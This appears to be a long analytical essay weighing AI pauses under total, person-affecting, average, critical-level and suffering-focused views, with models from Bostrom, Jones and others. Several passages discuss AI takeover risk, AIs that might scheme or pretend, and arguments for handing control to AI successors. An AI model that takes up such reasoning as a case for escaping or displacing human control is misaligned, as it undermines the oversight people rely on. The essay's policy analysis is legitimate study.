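Shah's main objection was that we know at least some humans want the best total outcome, but we don't know what unaligned AIs would want. In his toy model, there are a million possible sets of values, one of which is yours. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, so an AI aligned with humanity gives your values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI holds a random selection of *S* sets. The chance that yours is among them is *S* in a million, and your values would then get a weight of 1/*S*, so their expected weight is one in a million whatever *S* is. Aligned AI therefore gives your values a thousand times more expected weight, even though nearly all humans disagree with you.

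Barnett replied that the same argument applies to our grandchildren. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so values evidently change a lot without AI. A utilitarian who fears unaligned AI for this reason should be almost as afraid of the next generation. Shah was a little afraid of it, but expected future humans to be much more like us than AIs would be, because they share much more background with us.

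They also disagreed about why anyone is a utilitarian. Barnett thought wanting many good experiences is a simple idea that all sorts of intelligent beings might come up with, just as different civilisations might all build pyramids, and that AIs that learn from human writing would already know it. Shah thought people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and sympathise with others. AIs might lack any of these traits, so Shah thought they would probably be less utilitarian than humans on average.

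Humans may set a low standard for promoting total wellbeing. Barnett notes that people mostly create other conscious animals to use them, as in factory farming. Most people also want to preserve wilderness, even where a data centre could support a huge number of happy AIs. No country has tried the drastic measures to raise its birth rate that a strict total utilitarian might recommend. An AI that didn't care about wilderness or human birth rates might do more for total wellbeing than humans do, even without intending to.

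This fairly describes humans today, but much of the disagreement was about the word "unaligned". Barnett meant any AI that doesn't share human preferences exactly. Most employees don't share their employer's preferences exactly either, and they usually cooperate. Shah had been imagining something much stranger. They were close on the narrower question of whether alignment work is valuable to a total utilitarian. Shah agreed that it could be neutral or even harmful, and Barnett put the chance of harm above 30 per cent. They still disagreed about whether that possibility was a good reason to oppose a pause.

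The AIs that matter in evaluating a restriction are those that would take control without it. Cooperative AIs would seldom seize control, so the ones that did would probably be stranger, and care less about others, than the average AI under Barnett's broad definition. Barnett expects most unaligned AIs to ask for legal rights and find jobs. If they did, they might end up running most of the world without a takeover, and preventing that shouldn't count as a benefit of a restriction meant to prevent takeovers.

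### Value that somebody creates on purpose

In discussing the 2024 essay, Greenblatt said Barnett had paid too little attention to people who deliberately try to create good lives. Greenblatt expected almost all future value to come from these people, because a computer designed to run the happiest possible minds could produce far more wellbeing than one designed to do accounting.

Suppose computers doing ordinary work produce one unit of wellbeing each, and computers designed to support happy minds produce 1,000. If humans use 1 per cent of their computers for happy minds, those computers produce 10 units of wellbeing for every 0.99 units from the rest. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes if AIs use different shares of their computers for happy minds.

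| Share AIs use for happy minds | Wellbeing in the AI future | Compared with the human future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 11.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 100.9 | 9.2 |

A small group with unusual values can matter more than everyone else combined. Greenblatt thought such a group might get most of the computers even in a selfish society, because other people would rather spend their money on status. If 90 per cent of people compete for fancy land on Earth, the remaining 10 per cent can buy computers in distant galaxies cheaply.

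Barnett saw no reason to count happiness for less when its cause is selfish. An AI that makes itself happy adds as much to the total as an AI that makes someone else equally happy. Greenblatt agreed about the value of each experience but expected a selfish society to contain far fewer happy experiences. Ten billion people can't turn a galaxy's worth of computing power into happiness very efficiently, and they would need some reason other than their own pleasure to create trillions of others.

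It is still unclear whether humans or AIs would use the larger share for happy minds. Greenblatt trusts humans more because he expects thoughtful people to reach similar moral views after long reflection aided by much greater intelligence. Barnett has little faith in moral reflection and asked why, if it does lead everyone to the same views, AIs wouldn't reach them too.

Greenblatt roughly guessed that a future run by other humans would be worth between a twentieth and a fifth as much as the use of resources he would consider best, and one run by unaligned AIs between a hundredth and a twentieth as much. He was judging by the values he would hold after reflection, which he expects to be only roughly utilitarian. The AI future is worth 25 per cent as much as the human one if we compare his two high guesses, and 20 per cent if we compare his two low ones.

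### More minds, sooner

In February 2024 Barnett described faster AI development as a kind of "population accelerationism". The human population is growing slowly, whereas the number of AIs could grow as fast as people can build computers. He thought total utilitarianism might therefore clearly recommend speeding up AI.

Total utilitarianism favors faster development if nothing else changes, but only weakly, because an earlier start adds little to a very long future. Faster development would matter much only if it changed how large the population eventually becomes.

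Barnett also suggested that alignment might keep the population small. Aligned AIs could devote themselves to making a few billion humans extremely rich, while unaligned AIs might create many more beings, each with less. As in the repugnant conclusion, the larger, poorer population could have higher total welfare. Greenblatt thought both totals would be negligible compared with the value people created on purpose. He also wasn't sure that there would be more AIs, or that they would care about their own experiences.

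### Keeping the choice open

Delay might be worthwhile for a total utilitarian who has no idea whether AIs would make good successors. As one reader told Barnett, humans who stay in control can still hand over the universe if they later discover that AIs would do better, but if AIs take control and do badly, humans probably can't take it back.

Christiano made a similar argument in an essay about which AIs would be good successors. He warned against confusing an AI whose life matters morally with one whose goals are good. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve kindness, but still want to do something pointless with the universe. He thought its goals mattered more for the long-run future. He also thought it was just as accurate to compare AI successors with companies as with children, the comparison that people who feel warmly towards such AIs tend to make. As an example, he suggested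 that a successor might be like an automated PepsiCo, spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit.

Christiano's example of a possible good successor was a simulated civilisation. Researchers would simulate the Earth until evolution produced intelligent beings slightly less advanced than us, then show them the real world and put them in charge. Since they would live on fast computers, they could soon overtake us. The researchers might hand control only to a civilisation that would have done the same for another in its position. Christiano didn't think anyone was likely to build this, and he would strongly prefer aligned AI even if a promising successor were available. A LessWrong post about his essay, *thinking about morally valuable unaligned ai*, also reports this preference.

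Barnett objects that waiting isn't neutral, because the people alive now will die of old age and their descendants, who may have quite different values, will replace them. He therefore sees a choice between replacement by humans and replacement by AIs, and thinks it arbitrary to say that only the first keeps our options open. Greenblatt adds that keeping options open is valuable only if the people who have them would use them reasonably.

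Suppose the human future is worth 1 and AI successors are equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.2. The successors' average value is 1.1, so an immediate AI takeover is slightly better than permanent human control. If people wait, learn which kind of AI they have, and hand over only to the good kind, the average rises to 1.5. But if they would refuse even the good kind nine times out of ten, waiting is worth only 1.05. Waiting is better than immediate takeover only if people would hand over to the good kind more than 20 per cent of the time.

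In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) says that if humans stayed in charge and learned that the best world was an enormous one full of modest lives, they would probably refuse to create it. The blogger thinks AIs should eventually make most of the important decisions, because they could be wiser and kinder than humans and would take moral arguments seriously.

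Before putting AIs in charge, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that they aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, are willing to change their minds, and have stable preferences. They should also prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. This would take time, so even someone who wants AIs in charge could support a pause. The same essay warns that short-term efforts to keep AIs from taking over decisions could reduce the chance that a handover ever happens. If so, a restriction would give people time to identify good successors but also make them less willing to accept any.

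### A break-even test

These arguments can go into one rough test of whether an AI restriction is worthwhile. Let a human-guided future with no restriction be worth 1. In this future, people or AIs that share their goals make the main decisions. Let a future in which unaligned AIs have taken control be worth *r*. If the chance of a takeover is *P*, the expected value is

(1 − *P*) × 1 + *P* × *r* = 1 − *P*(1 − *r*).

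A restriction that lowers *P* by Δp therefore adds Δp(1 − *r*). Preventing a takeover saves everything if *r* is 0, as Bostrom assumes in his argument about extinction, and nothing if *r* is 1.

Suppose the restriction delays AI by *T* years. Each year of postponement loses *c*, mostly because galaxies move out of reach, and *b* is the extra risk per year that something else destroys civilisation while people wait for AI that would have made them safer. One participant in the 2024 thread thought this second cost might justify faster development even for someone who believes a takeover would be bad. The restriction also has some chance, *q*, of causing a norm against growth that lasts long enough to shape the far future and wouldn't have existed otherwise. If that happens, the future loses a share *s* of its value. When all these effects are small, we can simply add them up, so the delay is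 worthwhile if

Δp(1 − *r*) > *T*(*c* + *b*) + *qs*.

If *r* is 0.5, a ten-year delay that lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point (Δp = 0.01) has a benefit of 0.005. With *c* at 10⁻¹⁰ and *b* at 0.0001, waiting ten years loses 0.001, almost all of it from background risk. The net benefit is therefore 0.004 before counting the effect of the norm. If a lasting norm would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value, the delay does more harm than good once *q* exceeds 0.004/0.9, or about 0.44 per cent.

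The next table repeats this for other values of *r*, and for a delay that lowers takeover risk by ten percentage points. It gives the largest *q* at which the delay is still worthwhile.

| Value of the AI future, *r* | Takeover risk falls by 1 point | Takeover risk falls by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.44% | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | About zero | 1.0% |
| 1 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

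At Greenblatt's implied *r* of 0.2 to 0.25, the limit is between 0.7 and 0.8 per cent for the smaller reduction. If AIs would create vast suffering, *r* could be negative, and at an *r* of −1 the limit rises to about 2.1 per cent.

Delay hardly affects any of these results. A ten-year delay loses one part in a billion, which is a five-millionth of the benefit in the main example. A one in 900 million chance of a lasting norm would cause the same expected loss.

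The norm can easily decide the result. In the earlier example, a dislike of AI had a 6 per cent chance of becoming a general dislike of growth. If that general dislike had a 35 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and people made the decisive choices about space at that point, *q* would be about 2.1 per cent. With a one-point fall in takeover risk, the delay would fail even if the AI future were worthless. With a ten-point fall, it would pass easily at an *r* of 0.5 but fail at 0.9. These figures are invented, and *q* should be lower if people would often have turned against growth anyway. It could even be negative if the restriction prevented a disaster that would have turned people against technology.

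Background risk can also determine the result. The example assumes that waiting adds only 0.01 percentage points of risk a year. At the earlier figure of 0.05 points, which assumes that safe AI would quickly end all the other dangers, ten years of waiting add 0.5 percentage points of risk, or 0.005. That cancels the whole benefit in the main example, even before counting the norm's effect.

The test can also account for Barnett's reply to Denkenberger. If human control, once saved, has only a chance *h* of lasting, the benefit becomes *h*Δp(1 − *r*). In the main example, *h* must exceed 20 per cent for the delay to be worthwhile, even with no risk of a lasting norm. On these numbers, someone who thinks humans are 99 per cent likely to lose control eventually should reject that delay, although the stakes are still astronomical.

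### How much would a delay lower the risk?

Estimates of Δp differ enough that they alone can reverse the answer. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) compared plans that depend on different amounts of political support. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent with strong international cooperation and about ten years of safety work, and at 75 per cent with almost no effort on safety.

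The safer plan includes a lot of extra research and a controlled return to development as well as a ten-year delay, so the difference of 68 points isn't an estimate of the delay's effect alone. But if the delay accounted for a tenth of that difference, it would be worthwhile at an *r* of 0.5 unless *q* was above about 3.7 per cent, more than eight times the limit in the main example.

Barnett's estimate of Δp is close to zero. In January 2026 he argued that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared, and that pausing AI would mostly interrupt this process. He also pointed out that AI models had become better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines, and he saw no evidence that they were pretending. In the main example, a delay must lower takeover risk by at least 0.2 points to offset background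 risk, and Barnett might well think it wouldn't.

Learning from accidents works when people survive them and can still change the design. Engineers can study a plane crash because the rest of the world carries on, but humans might not get to study an AI takeover. Good behaviour in everyday conversations is only weak evidence about what an AI would do if it had a real chance to take control. Even if Barnett is right about learning through use, that doesn't clearly favour developing AI faster. As one reader told him, people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes quickly.

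These objections make a Δp of exactly zero hard to defend, but they don't support any particular number. A delay could also raise the risk if it moved research to less careful developers. Informed people's estimates of Δp range from about zero to several points or more, so the result of this test depends heavily on whose estimate we use.

### What the test leaves out

The calculation gives the human-guided future a fixed value of 1, but a delay could change how good that future is. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that an "unguided" future, in which nobody makes a serious effort to use resources well, would be worth less than a tenth of one that followed a compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible future. If the ordinary human future is an unguided one worth 1, then a compromise is worth more than 10. A delay that made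 the compromise 0.1 percentage points more likely would add at least 0.009, almost twice the benefit from preventing takeovers in the main example. A delay that made it less likely by the same amount would do as much harm.

Researchers might also use a delay to learn which AIs would be good successors. That could improve the AI future, raising *r*, even if they didn't prevent a takeover. With a 10 per cent chance of takeover, raising *r* from 0.50 to 0.55 would add 0.005, as much as the delay's entire benefit in the main example. Greenblatt thought influencing the goals of AIs that might seize power could be very valuable for this reason, though he preferred keeping humans in control.

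Measuring everything against the human future can be misleading. Suppose the AI future is equally likely to be ten times as good as the human one or a tenth as good. The average value of *r* is 5.05, so a takeover looks about five times as good as human control. But if the AI future is set at 1 instead, the human future averages 5.05. Avoiding this problem requires estimating the number and quality of lives in each future separately. Barnett says our ignorance about humans and AIs is symmetrical, but that doesn't mean *r* is 1. If a human future full of mistreated AIs would be worse than nothing, it can't serve as the unit of measurement.

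The test also allows only two kinds of future, though humans and AIs might share control for a long time. It treats background risk as constant, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to change as technology advances and people get richer.

Under total utilitarianism, the people alive now barely affect the calculation. In a future with 10²³ lives, even a billion deaths during the delay would matter about a hundred thousand times less than the loss from postponing that future.

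## Do other moral views reach a different verdict?

Most people care a lot about whether they and their families will die in the next few decades, so a calculation in which a billion deaths hardly matter leaves out much of what they value. On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, those deaths make up nearly the whole calculation, and galaxies moving out of reach don't matter. On this view, an AI restriction does harm mainly because people die waiting for treatments AI might have provided, and its main benefit is a lower chance that AI kills them.

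### Bostrom's surgery

In 2003, Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed. He analyzed this trade-off in 2026 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation still has heart disease. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who puts the gun down is safe.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

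(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom told one critic that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable based on this model, which leaves out a great deal. For example, it does not account for who gets the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires received it, average life expectancy would rise by four to five hours, and the tolerable risk would be about 0.001 per cent.

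### How long is it worth waiting?

People could also launch later, when AI is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 2.5 per cent (1/40) chance of dying in each year before the launch, and the risk from AI falls by a fixed proportion each year. If that risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of AI risk. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so these deaths roughly cancel the gain. The best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year removes 5 points and the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

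The table shows how three further assumptions change the best delay. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Future years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
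| Extra years of life have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, against 18 for an ordinary remaining life, so the limit in the launch-or-never model falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Diminishing returns to extra years of life also favour caution. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately.

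Lower mortality makes waiting safer. In one of Bostrom's more detailed scenarios, the system already exists, its initial risk is 50 per cent, and the best delay is 1.3 years. If ordinary medicine cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best delay would rise to 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a lower discount rate.

In these scenarios, safety research goes fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly towards advanced AI and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best delay shorter, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Someone who thinks that life after 70 adds little would wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients aged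 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

The basic model favours too short a delay because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, whereas people with 40 years left mostly die towards the end of those years. Among eight billion people, a 2.5 per cent rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent. With the real death rate in the same formula, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years, or slightly less if we allow for today's population getting older, instead of eight months. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, and this difference seems a good reason to take his advice.

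Even so, people who count only the present generation need a much larger safety benefit than total utilitarians do. About 8 per cent of the people alive today will die in the next ten years. If AI would have given all of them very long lives, a ten-year restriction can't be worthwhile for the present generation when the risk is below about 8 per cent, even if it removes the risk entirely. If the risk is 20 per cent, the restriction has to reduce it to about 13 per cent. A total utilitarian weighing only the loss of galaxies would accept the same delay for a reduction too small to detect.

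### Would our ancestors have gambled too?

One critic of Bostrom's paper said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humans would probably have gone extinct long ago. The simple model doesn't quite imply this, because it requires a chance of success above 3 per cent, and no alchemist's elixir came close to that. But if a medieval king had owned a potion with a one in ten chance of making everyone young and a nine in ten chance of killing them all, the model would have favoured using it. If the potion had killed them, we would never have existed, and that wouldn't count as a loss on a view that considers only the king's contemporaries.

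Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one component of a more complicated view, and that he wasn't defending it as the whole truth. He thinks philosophers can learn something by working out what each component implies. He also said that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The critic fairly answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

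Another objection is that Bostrom underrates the chance of extending life without superintelligence. His paper has eight scenarios for safety progress but gives no probability for an anti-ageing breakthrough, although he admits that one could push the best launch date back considerably. A defender pointed out that he does model falling death rates, but those results show only what would follow from a breakthrough, not how likely one is.

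The tolerable risk depends heavily on how likely ordinary medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it will give people now alive the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 40, or 448 years, and the tolerable risk falls from 97 to 68 per cent.

Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify a longer wait. But he noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. He does think there is a decent chance that current freezing methods already preserve people well enough. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

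Counting years of life also leaves out other things that people want. The mathematician Haggstrom says in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that working out the odds of an operation doesn't take the decision away from the patient. That answer works for surgery because the patient can say no, but nobody has proposed a way for eight billion people to refuse superintelligence individually.

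### Jones on wealth and survival

Bostrom's results depend mostly on longer lives, whereas Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with higher consumption. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and he asks how long people should keep using it.

They should continue as long as a year's extra growth is worth more than the risk. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years' consumption. A 1 per cent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 0.06 years' consumption, while 10 per cent growth adds 0.10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes more valuable, so they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption.

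How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. A value of 1 means logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln *c*, and people should stop when

6 + ln *c* = 10, so *c* = e⁴ ≈ 55.

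Consumption takes 40 years to grow 55-fold at 10 per cent a year. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is *e*⁻⁰·⁴, or about 67 per cent, so people with logarithmic utility should accept a one in three chance of extinction.

With risk aversion of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and each doubling of consumption closes only half of the remaining gap. A year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, so people should stop when

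7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* = 11/7 ≈ 1.57.

They reach that level in four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. With risk aversion of 3, the extinction risk is 2 per cent. If AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, Americans should turn it off immediately in all three cases.

Poorer people might disagree. With risk aversion of 2 and the higher danger, anyone who consumes less than about 86 per cent of the American average, a group that includes most people in the world, should want AI to continue, at least for a while.

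If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth wouldn't justify much risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, wellbeing on Jones's scale is 6 today and can never exceed 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that gain anyway. Jones finds that people should accept at most a 7 per cent one-off risk of extinction in return for unlimited consumption.

Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and have a 1 per cent annual chance of dying. The rest of their lives is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. If AI halves the death rate, this rises to 1/0.015, or about 67. That gain alone would offset a one-off extinction risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent. With 10 per cent growth as well, Jones puts the highest acceptable risk at 29 per cent for risk aversion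 of 2, compared with 4.9 per cent if AI doesn't lower mortality.

In 2024 Barnett cited this work when he suggested that delaying AI would probably be bad for people alive now if the risk of extinction was below one in three. The logarithmic version of the model is a weak basis for that figure, but the version with lower mortality gives a similar one. So whether people alive now should want a delay depends much more on how much AI improves medicine than on how rich it makes them.

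Barnett argues that people who accept that AI could be dangerous can't dismiss its medical benefits as speculation, because both require extremely capable AI. He is right that an AI too weak to do important research probably couldn't kill everyone. But destroying things is usually easier than repairing them, and new medicines, unlike new pathogens, have to pass clinical trials.

### When everyone dies at once

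In both models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to 10 per cent of people dying for certain, since each person's chance of death is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people don't see the two as equal. A reader of Bostrom's paper used this difference to challenge the 97 per cent figure, asking us to imagine killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet someone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

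Bostrom answered that his simplest model ignores how benefits and harms are distributed. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random group of people and letting a technology go ahead. Even so, it is hard to see why imposing a risk of death on everyone would be acceptable if imposing certain death on a random group would be an atrocity.

Giving future generations a little weight greatly changes the results. Another reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent.

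Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that developers who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. Sharing safety techniques with them may therefore not always reduce existential risk, since they might respond by launching earlier.

### Does the present generation lose from a norm against growth?

People alive now would lose a great deal from a norm that kept new medicine from them, but it would hardly matter to them whether the norm was permanent. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 60-year ban is as bad as a permanent one. The present generation therefore has a strong reason to worry about a pause that lasts decades, but almost no reason to worry about how many galaxies people settle afterwards.

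Some person-affecting views also count people who will be born later, but this gives critics of restriction only limited support. A worldwide restriction would change who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, almost no one alive would have existed without it. On a strict person-affecting view, these people therefore couldn't complain that the restriction had made them poorer. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and many take it as a reason to reject the strict view.

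### Average wellbeing

Average utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing, so a smaller future isn't a loss if the people in it are just as happy. On this view, a norm against growth is bad if it keeps people poor or ill, but it might be good if growth would otherwise fill the universe with AIs whose lives were only modestly happy.

Population size matters a little if average wellbeing is taken over everyone who has ever lived. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, many of them in great hardship. If their average wellbeing was 10 and future people will have 80, a larger future population would bring the overall average closer to 80.

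| Future people | Average over all of history |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 100 billion | 45 |
| 1 trillion | 73.6 |
| 10 trillion | 79.3 |
| 10²³ | 80 |

Extinction would be a disaster on these figures, because no better future would outweigh the bad past. But a norm that limited the future to ten trillion people instead of 10²³ would lower average wellbeing by less than 1 per cent. An average utilitarian can therefore care a lot about existential risk and very little about cosmic NIMBYism. The same reasoning applies to AI successors, since fairly few very happy AIs would be almost as good as a galaxy full of them.

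Few philosophers accept the average view without changes. It implies that having a happy child is bad if the child will be slightly less happy than average, and that whether to have one depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

### Lives above a critical level

On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some fixed positive level, and makes the world worse if its wellbeing is below that level. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, because adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse.

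In the earlier example, the small world has ten billion people with a wellbeing of 8 and the large world has a trillion with 5. With a critical level of 3, each person in the small world contributes 5 and each in the large world contributes 2. The totals are 50 billion and 2 trillion, so the large world is still much better. With a critical level of 6, the totals are 20 billion and minus 1 trillion, so the small world is better. The ranking switches at a critical level just under 5.

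Critical-level views can give as much weight to the size of the future as total utilitarianism does, but they may count a larger future as worse. If future lives would be well above the critical level, a lasting norm against growth is an enormous loss. If they would be slightly below it, the norm prevents an enormous harm, even though the people it keeps from existing would have been glad to be alive. Similarly, if AIs replaced humans, a few trillion blissful AIs would be wonderful, but a vast number of mildly contented ones could be worse than none.

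The view also has the ugly implication that creating one miserable person can be better than creating a hundred people with positive wellbeing. With a critical level of 6, creating a hundred people with a wellbeing of 5 lowers the total by 100, while creating one person at −10 lowers it by only 16.

### Preventing suffering

Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. On the strongest versions, an empty universe would be ideal. Weaker versions let happiness compensate for suffering, but only in much larger amounts. If a unit of suffering counts as much as 100 units of happiness, and every future life contains either one unit of happiness or one unit of suffering, a larger future is better only if fewer than 1 in 101 lives are miserable.

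Someone with this view could easily see a norm against settling space as a benefit. A norm against technology in general is less clearly a benefit, because it could leave people with painful diseases they might otherwise have cured. A small civilisation could also keep its factory farms for millions of years.

A suffering-focused view also does not clearly favour humans over AIs, since either might create suffering on a huge scale. One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the paper considers only AI that gives people long lives and AI that kills them. The commenter feared something worse than death, such as a few powerful people using obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Solving alignment would not prevent this, and very long lives would prolong each person's servitude.

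Another reader, who held a suffering-focused view, thought civilisation was in bad shape and might well fail to handle other dangers without AI's help. The reader thought this made launching superintelligence even less appealing, because a badly organised civilisation is more likely to build something terrible. Somebody who mainly wants a large, happy future might instead take civilisation's poor state as a reason to gamble on superintelligence.

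### Human survival for its own sake

Many people would say that humanity should survive whether or not this maximises anybody's wellbeing. Barnett calls this "human species preservationism" and considers it the main view on which long delays are clearly justified. Someone who holds this view could accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, and the billions of early deaths that would result, to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Barnett thinks the view is speciesist, because it values a human civilisation above an equally happy AI civilisation only because its members are human.

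The charge is fair against someone who thinks an AI's pain matters less than the same pain in a human. But someone can value a species without giving its members greater moral weight. They can think that replacing elephants with equally happy antelopes would be a loss, for example, without believing that elephants matter more than antelopes. Humanity's survival could be valuable in the same way, because of its languages, families and unfinished projects. Barnett could still ask how many human lives this is worth, and "billions" seems hard to defend.

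People alive now also want humanity to survive, so that preference counts even on some person-affecting views. The critic who raised the point about earlier generations was confident that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died.

It is less clear how much people would sacrifice to prevent one. Another commenter replied that birth rates are falling and that most politics concerns people already alive. The commenter also quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. People may care about humanity's future without caring enough to give up a cure for their parents.

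This view supports restricting AI more strongly than the others do, but it gives little reason to want a large civilisation. Ten billion people living on Earth would be enough until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. On this view, a norm against growth becomes a serious problem only if it leaves people unable to stop an asteroid or eventually to leave the planet.

### Comparing the views

| View | Postponing AI | Lasting norm against growth | AI replacing humans |
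|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Tiny loss | Enormous loss | Depends on how good the AIs' lives are |
| Only people alive now | Large loss if AI would extend lives | Large loss within their lifetimes, none later | Disaster if it kills them |
| Average utilitarianism | Small loss | Loss only if it makes lives worse | Gain if the AIs are happier |
| Critical-level view | Tiny loss or gain | Enormous loss or gain | Enormous loss or gain |
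| Suffering-focused view | Loss if it prolongs suffering | Possibly a gain | Depends on who would cause more suffering |
| Human survival | Almost no loss | Small loss unless it threatens survival | Almost total loss |

Only total utilitarianism and some critical-level views treat the loss of a vast future population as enormously bad. Critics of restriction who hold other views can still object to the deaths and poverty that a delay might cause, but they have to drop most of the argument about galaxies.

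Few people are certain which of these views is right. One way to decide is to multiply what is at stake on each view by the probability that the view is correct. Total utilitarianism would then nearly always prevail, because even a 1 per cent chance of 10²³ lives far outweighs eight billion people. But a critical-level view can count just as heavily in the opposite direction. Somebody who gives each of the two views a 10 per cent chance of being right would be deciding today's AI policy by guessing whether people in distant galaxies will be happy enough to exceed the critical level. The method also needs a common scale for comparing different moral views, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

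Bostrom mentions another approach, a "moral parliament", in which each view gets seats in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. They could often reach a deal because they care about different things. Delegates for people alive now want better medicine soon, and those for human survival want a low risk of extinction. Total utilitarians would readily accept a delay of a few years in exchange for safety, but would strongly oppose anything that might keep civilisation small for ever. All three groups might accept a short pause late in development, with a fixed end and a narrow rationale that doesn't apply to other technologies. A permanent ban would be much harder to agree on, and delegates focused on preventing suffering might refuse to support either plan without some protection against AI creating suffering on a vast scale.
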